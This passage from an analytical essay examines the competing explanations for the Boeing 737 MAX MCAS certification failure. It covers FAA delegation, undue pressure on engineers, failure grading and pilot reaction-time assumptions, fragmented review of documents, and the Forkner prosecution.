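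When the committee asked Muilenburg about the figure of 39 percent, he replied that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. He said that Boeing faced competitive pressure every day but that it never took priority over safety. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial airplanes division, added that the company regularly trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited its follow-up and agreed with it. The 97 percent figure is a weak defense, because employees can know how to report pressure and still be under it.

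The survey is limited as evidence about MCAS. If the unit then had about 1,500 members, as the OIG later counted, only around a third responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so. The respondents worked on Boeing's other aircraft as well as the MAX. The published results do not show that anyone pressured the engineer who asked about the sensor to keep quiet.

However, other evidence makes the general problem hard to dismiss. According to The Columbian, many Boeing engineers who worked for the FAA said in the OIG's own survey, carried out in the middle of the MAX program, that they felt undue pressure from managers. The OIG's final report cites documented cases in which managers pushed for a quick finding of compliance "without sufficient time to perform a review". In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal compliance action over undue pressure in the unit, for reasons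 unrelated to the Lion Air crash. Boeing asked for three extensions before replying, and the FAA did not accept the reply. The agency sent Boeing further letters of investigation on the same subject in June 2019 and March 2020.

### A hazard the FAA did know about

Another dispute over the MAX, which the House committee also investigated, suggests that the FAA did not always deal with a hazard it fully understood. This is some evidence against the view that Boeing's description was the main cause, because that view implies that a fully informed FAA would have acted.

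The dispute was about the cable that moves the rudder, the vertical control surface on the tail. If an engine breaks apart, fragments can cut the cable. In a 1997 issue paper on an earlier 737, the FAA warned Boeing that new engines or more thrust would make the FAA reconsider whether the flight controls had enough protection. In 2016, FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance on the MAX without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree to it. An expert panel concluded in January 2017 that the method did not meet the minimum level of safety in the regulations, and an oversight board agreed. FAA management overruled them all, against the recommendations of at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts.

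In a similar case on the 787, Boeing removed a layer of copper foil that protected the wing's fuel tanks from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's Boeing oversight office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA management reversed the decision. One FAA official told the committee's staff that he thought Boeing had gone ahead with production to make a refusal too expensive. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with starting production before approval. He said manufacturers could build whatever they liked at their own financial risk, as long as they did not deliver it without approval.

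The committee presents both cases as evidence that the FAA was too close to Boeing. The cases also weaken any explanation that attributes the MCAS failure only to missing information, because the FAA's experts had the information in both. A frank account of the redesign would have reached the same managers, under the same schedule pressure.

Even so, the rudder cable got a formal review, with written objections and a panel of engineers who had no stake in Boeing's delivery dates, while MCAS got none of this. A demand for a safer MCAS would probably have met less resistance than a demand to redesign the rudder controls, because the MAX already had a second angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing later changed the software to use both sensors.

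## The view that the rules were followed and the assumptions were wrong

Boeing and the FAA both concluded after the first crash that nobody had broken the certification rules. On this view, the people who certified the MAX followed the regulations but, like much of the industry, wrongly expected pilots to respond to a failure faster and more reliably than real crews do. If so, fuller disclosure by Boeing might have changed little, because an FAA engineer with the whole file would have judged it by the same assumption.

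### The case for the process

In December 2018, Boeing gave the FAA a presentation on how it had developed MCAS. It acknowledged that it had not repeated several tests after the 2016 redesign, but maintained that this broke no regulation. In January 2019, the FAA's Boeing oversight office began its own review, which according to the OIG was the agency's first detailed analysis of MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later gained access to a draft dated 8 February. In it, the reviewers agreed with Boeing, writing that their work "did not reveal any noncompliance". They noted some assumptions that Boeing had used and the FAA had accepted, but thought these needed no corrective action.

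The FAA never finished the review. An employee opened and printed the draft on 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the agency later said the crash had overtaken it. The draft supports Boeing less strongly than its conclusion suggests. The reviewers wrote that Boeing could back up details of its case with emails and internal coordination sheets, but that a reader could not trace all of these from the certification plans and the documents Boeing had submitted. They therefore judged compliance partly on evidence the FAA may not have had when it certified the aircraft. It is unclear whether they read the MCAS sheets, which contained the finding about slow pilot reactions.

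FAA officials expressed a similar view in public and to Congress. On 14 February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues told two senior members of the House committee that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". In May, after the second crash, Elwell said there was no evidence that the agency had failed in its review of the MAX.

The Special Committee made the fullest version of this argument. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process and tried in good faith to comply, that the FAA had correctly allowed an amended certificate, and that the agency had "acted appropriately" in choosing which plans to examine itself. Both Boeing and the FAA had flown the aircraft with MCAS working and switched off. The FAA had also kept the authority to approve the flight control system for several years before delegating it. The committee says at one point that the FAA kept this authority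 through the end of certification, which is an overstatement, since the agency delegated approval of the stabilizer assessment to Boeing's unit three months before it issued the certificate.

More importantly, its summary says that FAA rules and protocols did not require anyone to test MCAS for a mechanical failure combined with a human one. Boeing and the FAA could therefore follow every required step without asking what would happen if the sensor failed and the pilot responded slowly.

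The Special Committee rejected the charge that delegation was "self-certification" and recommended keeping the system. It also told the FAA and industry to address concerns about undue pressure and to clarify when company representatives could speak directly to FAA specialists. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was much more critical of how the FAA handled MCAS. It agreed that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved, but said the FAA had not been sufficiently involved with MCAS.

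The Special Committee attributed the error to the assumptions. It wrote that, with hindsight, several assumptions about pilot performance and training "may no longer be accurate in today's global aviation system". It also found that nobody had required or presented an assessment of total operational risk.

These conclusions are narrower than they sound because the Secretary of Transportation had told the committee to review the process and not to evaluate the aircraft or any of the assumptions behind it. The five members described their approach as collaborative, with no mandate to find fault. They were well placed to judge whether Boeing and the FAA had taken the prescribed steps, but not whether the assumptions had been reasonable when Boeing made them. The report lists "well-understood engineering assumptions" among the good features of the MAX program, but questions several of those assumptions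 in the next paragraph.

The House committee accepted much of the same evidence but reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed" if an aircraft could comply with the rules and crash twice in five months. The two committees therefore disagree less about whether Boeing complied than about how far compliance ensures safety.

### How engineers grade a failure

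An assumption about pilots could determine the design of MCAS because of how safety engineers grade failures. They class each failure by its worst likely effect, and each class has a limit on how often the failure may occur. The table lists the commonly used limits per flight hour, along with Boeing's grades for MCAS.

| Grade | Effect | Highest probability allowed | MCAS failure with this grade |
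|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | MCAS stops working |
| Major | Less control or noticeably more work | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | False activation in normal flight |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew may struggle to cope | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | False activation in a wind-up turn |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | None |

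Each step up the scale makes the limit a hundred times stricter. The top grade also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had graded a false activation as catastrophic, it could not have left MCAS dependent on one sensor.

The redesign did not change these grades. Boeing also considered the failure less dangerous than a runaway stabilizer, in which the trim motor keeps running toward its limit. The Special Committee reports this judgment without disputing it. Pilots already trained for a runaway stabilizer, so they would presumably cope if MCAS failed in a similar but milder way. This argument was reasonable for the first version, which stopped after 0.6 degrees. The second version moved the stabilizer more than four times as far before stopping, and it could then start again.

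The hardware may have stayed within the limit for the "major" grade, which was one false activation per 100,000 flight hours, or two in 200,000. Airlines had nearly 400 MAXs when regulators grounded the aircraft, and an airliner commonly flies around 3,000 hours a year, so the fleet had probably flown well over 200,000 hours by then. This rough estimate, based on only two sensor faults, suggests that false activations were about as rare as the grade required, and that the grade itself was wrong. This is good evidence for the view that the error lay in the assumptions, because the grade depended on assumptions about what pilots would do.

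### Credit for rare flight conditions

The "hazardous" grade should have been harder to satisfy. It allows a failure only once in 10 million flight hours, a very demanding target for a system that relies on one vane on the outside of an aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's safety assessment met the target by factoring in how seldom an airliner flies in the conditions where the failure would be hazardous.

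Boeing took the probability of being in those conditions as 1 in 1,000. It then multiplied this by the probability that the system would fail:

10⁻⁴ (system failure) × 10⁻³ (relevant flight conditions) = 10⁻⁷

With the credit, a system that failed once in 10,000 hours could meet a target of one failure in 10 million hours. Over 10 million hours it would fail about 1,000 times, but on average only one of those failures would happen in the rare conditions.

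The panel objected to Boeing's taking the figure of 1 in 1,000 from an FAA guide to flight testing, where such probabilities help decide which combinations of failures and flight conditions test pilots should fly. In the panel's view, the FAA did not intend the figure for calculating whether a system was reliable enough, and using it that way was not standard industry practice. The panel also found no formal record of which parts of the various FAA guides Boeing was relying on, and thought the FAA should have documented its agreement to that combination of guidance.

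A more basic problem is that the calculation is sound only if the other 999 failures do little harm. That was plausible for the first version of MCAS, with its g-force condition, but not for the redesign, which a false reading alone could trigger in an ordinary climb. Because of the credit, the milder grade also set the stricter limit in practice. A hazardous failure with the credit could occur once in 10,000 hours, while a major failure without it could occur only once in 100,000 hours. The safety of MCAS therefore depended heavily on whether "major" was the right grade.

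### Where the four seconds came from

Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds came from FAA guidance, which gives a pilot one second to recognize a malfunction and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the three seconds to July 1968 guidance on autopilots, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly because it was less reliable.

The FAA's guidance told test pilots to wait three seconds after recognizing a failure before starting to recover. Without that wait, a test pilot, who knows which failure is coming, could correct it at once and make the aircraft look safer than it is. The guidance does not predict how long an airline pilot would take, although the House committee describes it as presuming that pilots will complete the procedure within four seconds.

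Manufacturers nevertheless came to use the delay as a design assumption. On the MAX, Boeing reasoned that in four seconds MCAS would move the stabilizer only a little over one degree, which a pilot could easily overcome. Under the guidance, recognition could take longer for some failures, but manufacturers had to justify their figure only if they assumed less than one second, so a company could use the standard number without defending it.

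The panel found no studies to support the FAA's figures, and several that suggested pilots respond more slowly. In FAA research, some private pilots took many seconds, and in some cases many minutes, to recognize and respond to a malfunction. Private pilots have less training than airline crews, so this evidence is only suggestive. A 2013 NASA study is more relevant because it tested active airline pilots on abnormal events. They also took substantially longer to respond than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event.

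Boeing made a second assumption, also from FAA flight-test guidance, that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately trim them away. The company therefore thought repeated activations were no worse than one, because each would start from the same safe position if the pilot had fully restored the trim. The panel concluded from the preliminary accident reports that neither crew had responded as quickly as this assumption required.

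These findings partly support Boeing, which did not invent the four-second assumption to get MCAS certified. The FAA would have accepted the same number from any manufacturer. But relying on an industry-wide assumption is harder to excuse when a company has evidence against it.

### The ten-second run

Boeing had such evidence from a November 2012 simulator test, in which one pilot responded to a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds and another took more than ten. The slower pilot was late to use the cutout switches, which disconnect the trim motor, and the crew worked together less. According to Boeing's coordination sheets, the slow reaction was catastrophic because the crew could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed.

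Boeing repeated this finding in six versions of the sheet from 2015 to June 2018, by which time the MAX had been carrying passengers for a year. The sheets give about four seconds as the "typical" reaction time. They grade the failure as hazardous "with pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork", so the lower grade required both training and teamwork. Boeing would say that existing training for a runaway stabilizer met this requirement. That depends on pilots recognizing a false MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

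The test is limited evidence because it involved two pilots in a steep high-speed turn, years before the redesign. A slow response in an ordinary climb might not have had the same result. But results from two pilots support a four-second response time no better than a ten-second one. One of Boeing's test pilots had responded too slowly to meet the assumption in a simulator test of that failure, which was at least a reason to test more pilots.

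The result did not reach the people who might have asked for that. Teal told the House committee that he learned of the ten-second reaction only while preparing for his 2020 interview, and Leverkuhn had not known of it either. Bahrami said in December 2019 that he still did not know of it, although the committee had released the document at a widely reported hearing five weeks earlier. He also did not know of the FAA's own estimate of the risk of further MAX crashes.

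The argument from shared assumptions is weakest here. The FAA had accepted a general figure for how quickly pilots react, but it had not knowingly chosen that figure over a contrary result for this system. An FAA engineer who knew of that result might still have dismissed one slow test pilot as an outlier, as Boeing's engineers seem to have done, but would have had to make a judgment instead of relying on a number that nobody had questioned since 1968.

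### What the accident board recommended

The NTSB published its findings on these assumptions in September 2019. It compared the two accident flights with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which MCAS also activated falsely but the crew landed safely. Each of the three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

The board's explanation was that Boeing had tested the wrong experience. Its simulator pilots had dealt with unwanted stabilizer movement by itself. On the real flights, the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off a series of other warnings. A bulletin that Boeing sent to airlines after the Lion Air crash lists what a crew might see and feel:

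- the control column shaking to warn of a stall, on one side only;
- alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed;
- an autopilot that disconnected or would not engage;
- growing nose-down force on the controls.

Several of these have their own procedures, so the crew had to work out which problem to deal with first. Boeing had never tested how the combination would affect a pilot's ability to recognize the stabilizer problem.

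The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess every MAX failure for which it had assumed immediate and correct pilot action, this time taking account of all the accompanying alerts, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might act differently. It wanted the same for other American airliners, and asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators. For the longer term, it recommended that the FAA develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots, write them into its rules, and set standards for cockpit systems that help crews tell which warning matters most.

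The recommendations mostly support the view that the assumptions were at fault, since adequate methods would have made them unnecessary. However, the board also cast doubt on the claim that Boeing had followed the rules. The House committee quotes the board's point that the system safety regulation already required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would receive and the corrective action it would have to take. An analysis that left out most of the warnings does not seem to fit that requirement well, even if the FAA accepted the analysis.

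The Joint Authorities Technical Review had doubts too, and asked the FAA to recheck whether the aircraft complied with regulations on the autopilot, the flight manual and stall tests. It also found that, for MCAS, Boeing had departed from its own instructions for safe design by relying on the pilot first. The instructions told engineers to remove a hazard, or protect against it with design features and warnings, before relying on the pilot.

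### Whether better-trained crews would have coped

Boeing and the FAA both emphasized the pilots' part in the crashes. Their argument deserves a serious answer because a pilot could stop MCAS by countering it with the trim switches on the control column and then disconnecting the trim motor. Pilots were already trained in the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, and a different Lion Air crew had survived the same fault on the flight before the crash. By the time of the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Boeing and the FAA had sent every operator instructions for dealing with the fault. Bahrami defended this reliance on crews to the House committee's staff, saying that pilots were "part of the system".

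Training standards also differ between countries. The FAA requires 1,500 hours of flying before a pilot can join a US airline, while some other authorities let co-pilots start with only a commercial license. The Special Committee noted that manufacturers design for an "average pilot" who takes the right action at the right time, and that the average pilot's skills may vary from country to country.

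This is a reason to design for less experienced crews, not an excuse for the design. The committee points out that most American-designed aircraft are registered abroad, and Boeing knew who its customers were. Yet it assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review found unwarranted. Some airlines, such as Air Canada, had bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight was a new pilot who had gone straight to the MAX.

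US flight data also cannot show whether American crews would have done better, because analysts who searched the data after the crashes found no case of runaway trim on a MAX. The nearest evidence comes from the 2012 simulator test and the NASA study. In both, highly qualified pilots took longer to respond than the assumption allowed.

The procedure was also more complicated than it looked. Pilots needed to trim the nose back up with the electric switches before disconnecting the motor. If they disconnected it too early, they had to move the stabilizer by turning a cockpit wheel by hand, which takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further the stabilizer is out of position. The panel found that the MAX training syllabus covered a runaway stabilizer but did not specifically teach pilots about this force. Boeing's bulletin after the Lion Air crash described the repeated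 nose-down movements without naming MCAS.

Even if the pilots made mistakes that a better crew would have avoided, a safety assessment has to allow for some crews making them. If MCAS activated falsely once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that the "major" grade allowed, the resulting crashes would stay below one in a billion hours only if fewer than one crew in 10,000 failed to recover. Better training would have helped more crews recover, but hardly enough to reach that rate, especially if their manuals had never mentioned the system.

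## The view that review in pieces hid the change

Boeing maintains that it told the FAA many times about the low-speed version of MCAS, but key FAA engineers who worked on certifying the aircraft say they did not know about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's findings suggest how both statements could be true. Information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through separate documents and groups of people, and nobody there put the fragments together.

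### The panel and its evidence

Bahrami commissioned the review for the FAA in June 2019. Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB, chaired it. The other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The FAA's members had taken no part in certifying the MAX.

The panel met in person three times, for four weeks in all. Its members questioned FAA and Boeing staff and spent two weeks reading the compliance documents that Boeing held. The findings are the panel's conclusions, but members did not have to agree on the recommendations, so some may have had little support.

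The FAA asked the panel to review only the flight control system and related matters. US export controls and the confidentiality rules for accident investigations kept some information from it. More importantly for the dispute over disclosure, the panel never saw what Boeing had presented in its briefings to the FAA, so it could judge what an engineer would have learned about MCAS from the paperwork, but not what Boeing's staff had said in a meeting.

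### One function, many documents

Because the MAX had an amended certificate, Boeing submitted many of its documents as revisions of those for the previous 737, each covering one system. MCAS involved the flight control computer, an angle-of-attack sensor and the stabilizer, so its description was spread across several revisions. The panel found that an FAA engineer could not easily tell from them what MCAS was for, how Boeing had built it or what it connected to.

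According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the Changed Product Rule should work from the top down, starting from the assumption that a change affects the whole aircraft. Boeing instead worked from the bottom up, presenting each change separately with the areas it affected and showing that these met particular regulations.

This approach could miss parts of the aircraft that affected a change but were not altered by it, such as the angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had not changed the sensors from the previous 737, and MCAS did not alter how they worked, so they did not count as an area that the change affected, even though they affected MCAS. A false reading could now move the stabilizer as well as set off warnings, and the panel concluded that this undermined Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to a bad sensor. Boeing had carried those assumptions over from earlier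 aircraft without formally validating them. The panel recommended that reviews also cover the areas that affect a change.

Another rule, on equipment that pilots use, requires a manufacturer to show that a trained crew can work safely with each system on its own and with the systems in combination. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a system that had to meet this rule. Nobody marked it for extra attention from human factors specialists or designed human factors tests for it.

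The FAA had noticed the risk of judging changes one at a time. In an issue paper on pilot training, it raised the concern that the differences between the MAX and the previous 737 might together be too great for Level B training to cover. Boeing replied that its earlier amended certificates set no precedent for such an assessment and that FAA guidance did not require one. The FAA accepted this on 26 January 2016, two months before the MCAS redesign. It dropped a reasonable concern because its own guidance did not require the assessment, not because Boeing had hidden anything.

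Boeing had analyses that covered several systems together, but it did not give the FAA some of the most useful ones. The panel thought the FAA should have received the analysis of how failures might spread through the aircraft, as the European regulator had already recommended. Boeing also did not submit the safety assessment for the whole aircraft. The panel heard that the certification authorities had agreed to this, but the only record it could find was their acceptance of the plan. The failure analysis alone would not have revealed the problem, because Boeing had not updated it for MCAS, but an engineer who already knew about the redesign might have noticed the omission.

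The panel would have accepted Boeing spreading the analysis over several documents if they were well organized and clearly recorded how the complete function might fail. It would not expect a manufacturer to write a separate safety assessment for every control law, a rule in the software that turns sensor readings into movements.

The panel had difficulty following the paperwork, and the FAA's own reviewers had much the same trouble with the safety assessment after the Lion Air crash. The panel's difficulty was therefore probably not just a result of its members having only two weeks with files that FAA engineers had worked with for years. The Special Committee, which was far kinder to Boeing and the FAA, also acknowledged that communications were sometimes fragmented, which it blamed on the complexity of combining old and new technology in one aircraft.

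### Who at the FAA knew

The fullest evidence on this comes from a factual timeline, without recommendations, that the Department of Transportation OIG (2020) compiled at the request of the Transportation Secretary and members of Congress. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the auditors' finding that flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training "told us they were unaware of the revision to MCAS".

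| Group | Its job | What it knew about the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| FAA test pilots | Fly the aircraft to check how it handles | Knew by the summer of 2016 |
| FAA certification engineers | Judge whether the design complies | Key engineers said they did not know |
| FAA Aircraft Evaluation Group | Decide what pilots must learn | Staff who approved the training level said they did not know |
| Boeing's authorized representatives | Make findings on the FAA's behalf | At least four had access to the new 2.5-degree limit |

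The engineers and training staff gave these answers after two crashes, when admitting that they knew would have been uncomfortable. But the out-of-date documents support their answers.

The test pilots' knowledge was also incomplete. A pilot on a certification flight would normally see MCAS working properly, with a sensor that gave true readings. The danger came from a false reading, and engineers were supposed to find that kind of problem in the safety assessment. But the FAA's engineers had an analysis of the old MCAS, while the pilots who knew about the new version had little reason to study how it could fail. Either group could have discovered that the analysis was out of date by talking to the other, but it seems that nobody was responsible for making sure they did.

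The Aircraft Evaluation Group was in a worse position because, the panel concluded, its training board had received too little information to realize that anything was missing. Boeing's draft pilot manual originally described MCAS, but no formal process required specialists in other fields to agree before the description was removed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA official who approved the removal did not know about the redesign.

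### What Boeing says it disclosed

Boeing issued a statement on 20 October 2019, after the press published messages between two of the company's pilots. In the statement, reproduced in Aviation24.be's *Boeing reacts to the publication of 2016 instant messages*, the company said it had briefed the FAA and foreign regulators "on multiple occasions about MCAS's final configuration". It also said that the aircraft used in the FAA's training-related flight tests in August 2016 had the low-speed version. According to Boeing's account in BusinessLIVE's *Boeing does damage control after leaked messages about anti-stall system* (2019), FAA staff saw that version operate during certification flights between August 2016 and January 2017.

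The claim about the training flights and the training staff's statement that they did not know can both be true. MCAS worked without a command from the pilots and only at an abnormally high angle of attack, so someone could fly the aircraft for hours to evaluate training without seeing it act. Having the software on board gave the evaluators a chance to learn about the change, but it hardly amounted to telling them.

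Boeing's claim about the briefings is stronger, since even the House committee accepts that some of the company's communications with the FAA included the new operating range. But Boeing could say it "informed the FAA" after telling only a test pilot, even if the engineer responsible for the safety assessment never heard about it. The certification plans were the obvious place to tell everyone at once, and Boeing did not update them.

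The Transportation Department said in response to the OIG's timeline that "a lack of effective communication" between the FAA and Boeing had hampered certification (The New Daily, 2020). This is true but incomplete, because the test pilots and the engineers both worked for the FAA. The House committee also criticized communication between FAA offices as fragmented and ad hoc.

### How the FAA gave up the two safety assessments

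The FAA initially kept control of both documents where an analysis of the new MCAS belonged. Boeing had proposed that the agency delegate every compliance finding in the plan for the elevator and stabilizer. On 14 April 2015 the FAA agreed to delegate several items but kept the stabilizer safety assessment. It also kept the assessment of the flight control computer, one of three documents in the autopilot plan that the NTSB linked directly to MCAS.

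Near the end of the program, the FAA handed approval of the stabilizer assessment to Boeing in December 2016 and approval of the flight control computer assessment a month later. The second decision is harder to defend because the FAA had found mistakes and then let Boeing judge whether it had fixed them, though the corrections may have been minor.

The assessments still described the old MCAS while the FAA had them, so delegating them did not hide the redesign in either case. But it removed one of the last chances for an FAA engineer to compare the analysis with the aircraft the agency's pilots were flying.

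The same shift took place across the program. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that the FAA at first delegated the acceptance of about 40 percent of the certification plans. If there were 93 plans, it delegated about 37 and kept about 56. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 and kept 12, so it had handed over more than 40 of the plans it first kept. The two totals differ slightly, perhaps because the number of plans changed during the program, but this hardly affects the result.

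The House committee reads too much into the number when it describes the 79 plans as nearly 90 percent of the FAA's certification tasks. Plans differ in size and importance, and the FAA could delegate most of a plan while keeping one document in it, as it did with the stabilizer. The November count also came before the FAA delegated either MCAS assessment. The number of plans a regulator keeps doesn't show whether it will catch a dangerous system.

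### Whether the amount of delegation mattered

This is close to the panel's position that extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. The regulator has to know enough to judge independently whether the manufacturer has proposed the right tests and analyses, and the panel found that the FAA could not make that judgment for MCAS.

The stabilizer assessment supports the panel's view. The FAA kept responsibility for reviewing it for 20 months. Boeing redesigned MCAS during that time, but the agency's engineers did not learn of the change through their review.

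Yet the panel's evidence suggests that the amount of delegation and the quality of oversight are hard to separate. The panel counted 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office, only six of them senior, and two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programs. It thought that a staff shortage may have kept FAA specialists out of the MAX program, and that engineers who had not been involved might lack the insight to assess compliance. An office that small has to delegate a great deal, and its engineers then know less about the work they are supposed to oversee. The panel's condition for delegation may therefore be hard to meet when a regulator delegates almost everything.

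Boeing's authorized representatives could have made up for this by talking to the FAA directly, but company procedures discouraged it. A representative with a question had to try to resolve it within Boeing's unit first. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact only on technical points, to help the representative understand a documented FAA method of showing compliance. The representative then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. These rules may help explain why the engineer who worried about the single sensor and the repeated activations took his questions to colleagues. They do not excuse the lack of follow-up, but they suggest that he could have decided not to contact the FAA without anyone telling him not to.

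### Whether the fragments suited Boeing

Critics of Boeing can accept everything the panel found and still blame the company. The House committee quotes the panel on fragmentation, then says that such findings make the 2013 plan to describe MCAS as part of speed trim "even more notable". If MCAS was an addition to speed trim, its hazards belonged in a revision of an existing document. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had updated the previous 737's hazard assessments for speed trim and the flight control computer, but had apparently not used them to look for new hazards. Its members recommended a new hazard assessment for every new function. Describing MCAS as part of speed trim made it easier for Boeing to avoid one.

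Another good argument from the critics is that Boeing had a single document, its internal coordination sheet, that brought together much of the information about MCAS. Boeing apparently never submitted it to the agency, which is partly why the agency had to work from fragments.

It is less likely that Boeing divided up the information to mislead the FAA. Submitting revisions was normal for an amended certificate, and Boeing's engineers did not think of MCAS as new, partly because a version was already flying on the Air Force tanker. Boeing's staff were confused too, including the chief project engineer who approved the redesign. The panel found that each of Boeing's system teams assessed the safety of the system it designed, and the panel could not identify an independent group that coordinated the assessments. Boeing relied heavily on test pilots to judge how the parts worked together, but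 the pilots depended on the same scattered documents. The coordination sheets were also separate from the database of design requirements, so no routine check showed whether their assumptions still held.

Review in pieces explains how so many people could know something about MCAS while the FAA missed the danger. It does not explain why Boeing left the formal documents out of date after the redesign, though the company's interest in avoiding extra certification work and training is a plausible part of the reason. It also does not excuse the FAA, which could have demanded a fuller account. When the FAA recertified the MAX in 2020, it made the compliance findings for the design changes itself instead of delegating them. According to HSToday, it also required Boeing to submit a document showing how the changes affected the speed trim system and the safe operation of the aircraft.

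## The view that the regulator was deceived

The US Justice Department built its criminal case over MCAS around two Boeing technical pilots who dealt with the FAA about manuals and training. Prosecutors alleged that the two learned in November 2016 that MCAS worked at low speeds and hid this from the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group so that airlines would not have to train MAX pilots in a simulator. Boeing admitted the allegation in January 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted the only individual prosecutors had charged.

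### What Boeing had told the training group

Boeing made its admissions in the statement of facts attached to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), under which prosecutors charged the company but put off the case for three years on certain conditions. The statement identifies the two pilots only as "Boeing Employee-1", who was Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, and "Boeing Employee-2", a member of his team who later succeeded him.

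Forkner's team had to give the Aircraft Evaluation Group everything relevant to the group's Flight Standardization Board report. That report contains the group's training decision and lists what the manufacturer must tell pilots about certain systems. A separate Boeing team supplied the evidence that the aircraft met safety standards to a different part of the FAA, which had its own managers. Boeing's engineers could therefore tell the FAA's engineers about a design change without anyone who worked on training hearing about it.

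In June 2015, Forkner and his colleagues told the group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8. This was true at the time, but the redesign extended the range down to about Mach 0.2, so MCAS could activate at nearly every speed the MAX flew, including just after takeoff. Boeing admitted that it disclosed this change only to FAA staff on the airworthiness side. That side included both the test pilots who knew about the change and the certification engineers who said they did not, so the admission does not contradict the engineers.

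### The request to remove MCAS from the manual

Forkner emailed the FAA his request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual about three hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not show that he knew of the change, although the timing suggests that he did. His email mentioned an earlier discussion of the removal, so he may have been following up on a plan he made before the redesign was approved. If he knew only the first version of MCAS, he was right to say that it operated only far outside normal flight.

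The prosecutors' dates also favor him on this point, because the conspiracy they alleged began in November 2016 and so did not include the March request. When Boeing and the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual, it is quite possible that neither person in the exchange knew what Boeing's leaders had approved that morning.

### The messages of November 2016

On 16 August 2016, the Aircraft Evaluation Group provisionally decided that pilots of the previous 737 would need only Level B training. Forkner told colleagues that the approval was given "assuming no significant systems changes to the airplane". On 10 November, he warned them about a proposed change to another part of the flight controls. He wrote that telling the regulators there was a difference after all "would be a huge threat to that differences training determination".

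Five days later, Forkner was flying a MAX simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. In a chat with the second pilot that day, he wrote that MCAS was now active down to Mach 0.2 and was "running rampant in the sim on me". His colleague first replied that they would have to update the description of speed trim in the manual. Forkner then wrote, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and his colleague answered, "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case".

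According to the statement of facts, they instead left the FAA's training staff with the old description:

- Soon after the simulator session, a member of the Aircraft Evaluation Group asked Forkner about it. He did not mention the wider speed range.
- On 22 November, Boeing returned the group's draft report with proposed edits. Forkner's included deleting a reference to MCAS because "it's outside normal operating envelope".
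- On 17 January 2017, he reminded the group by email to delete MCAS, for the same reason.

The group published its report on 5 July 2017. It required no more than Level B training and did not mention MCAS.

After the messages became public in October 2019, Boeing said that Forkner, through his lawyer, had described them as a reaction to a simulator that was not working properly. The chat gives this some support, since "running rampant" could describe a fault and he attributed the explanation to a simulator engineer instead of stating it as fact. But Boeing admitted that around the same time he asked a senior engineer on the MAX program about MCAS. The engineer confirmed that it could activate outside a high-speed wind-up turn and suggested experts who could tell him more. If that conversation took place as Boeing described it, Forkner had good reason to doubt what he told the FAA a few days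 later.

The second pilot's conduct after the Lion Air crash is harder to explain as confusion. He told a member of the Aircraft Evaluation Group that he had not known about the wider range, though he had discussed it with Forkner two years earlier. He also caused Boeing to give the group a presentation stating that both sides had agreed to remove MCAS from the report. That was true, but the group had relied on a description that both pilots knew was out of date.

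### Forkner's trial

A federal grand jury in Texas indicted Forkner in October 2021 on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving the FAA and thereby defrauding the US airlines that were buying the MAX. Judge Reed O'Connor, who also oversaw the case against Boeing, dismissed the aircraft-parts counts before trial because he found that MCAS was not a "part" under the statute, although Boeing had admitted in its own settlement that it was.

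At the trial in Fort Worth in March 2022, Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had expanded MCAS without telling him, and that he was taking the blame for other people's failures. The jury acquitted him of the remaining counts on 23 March, after deliberating for less than two hours.

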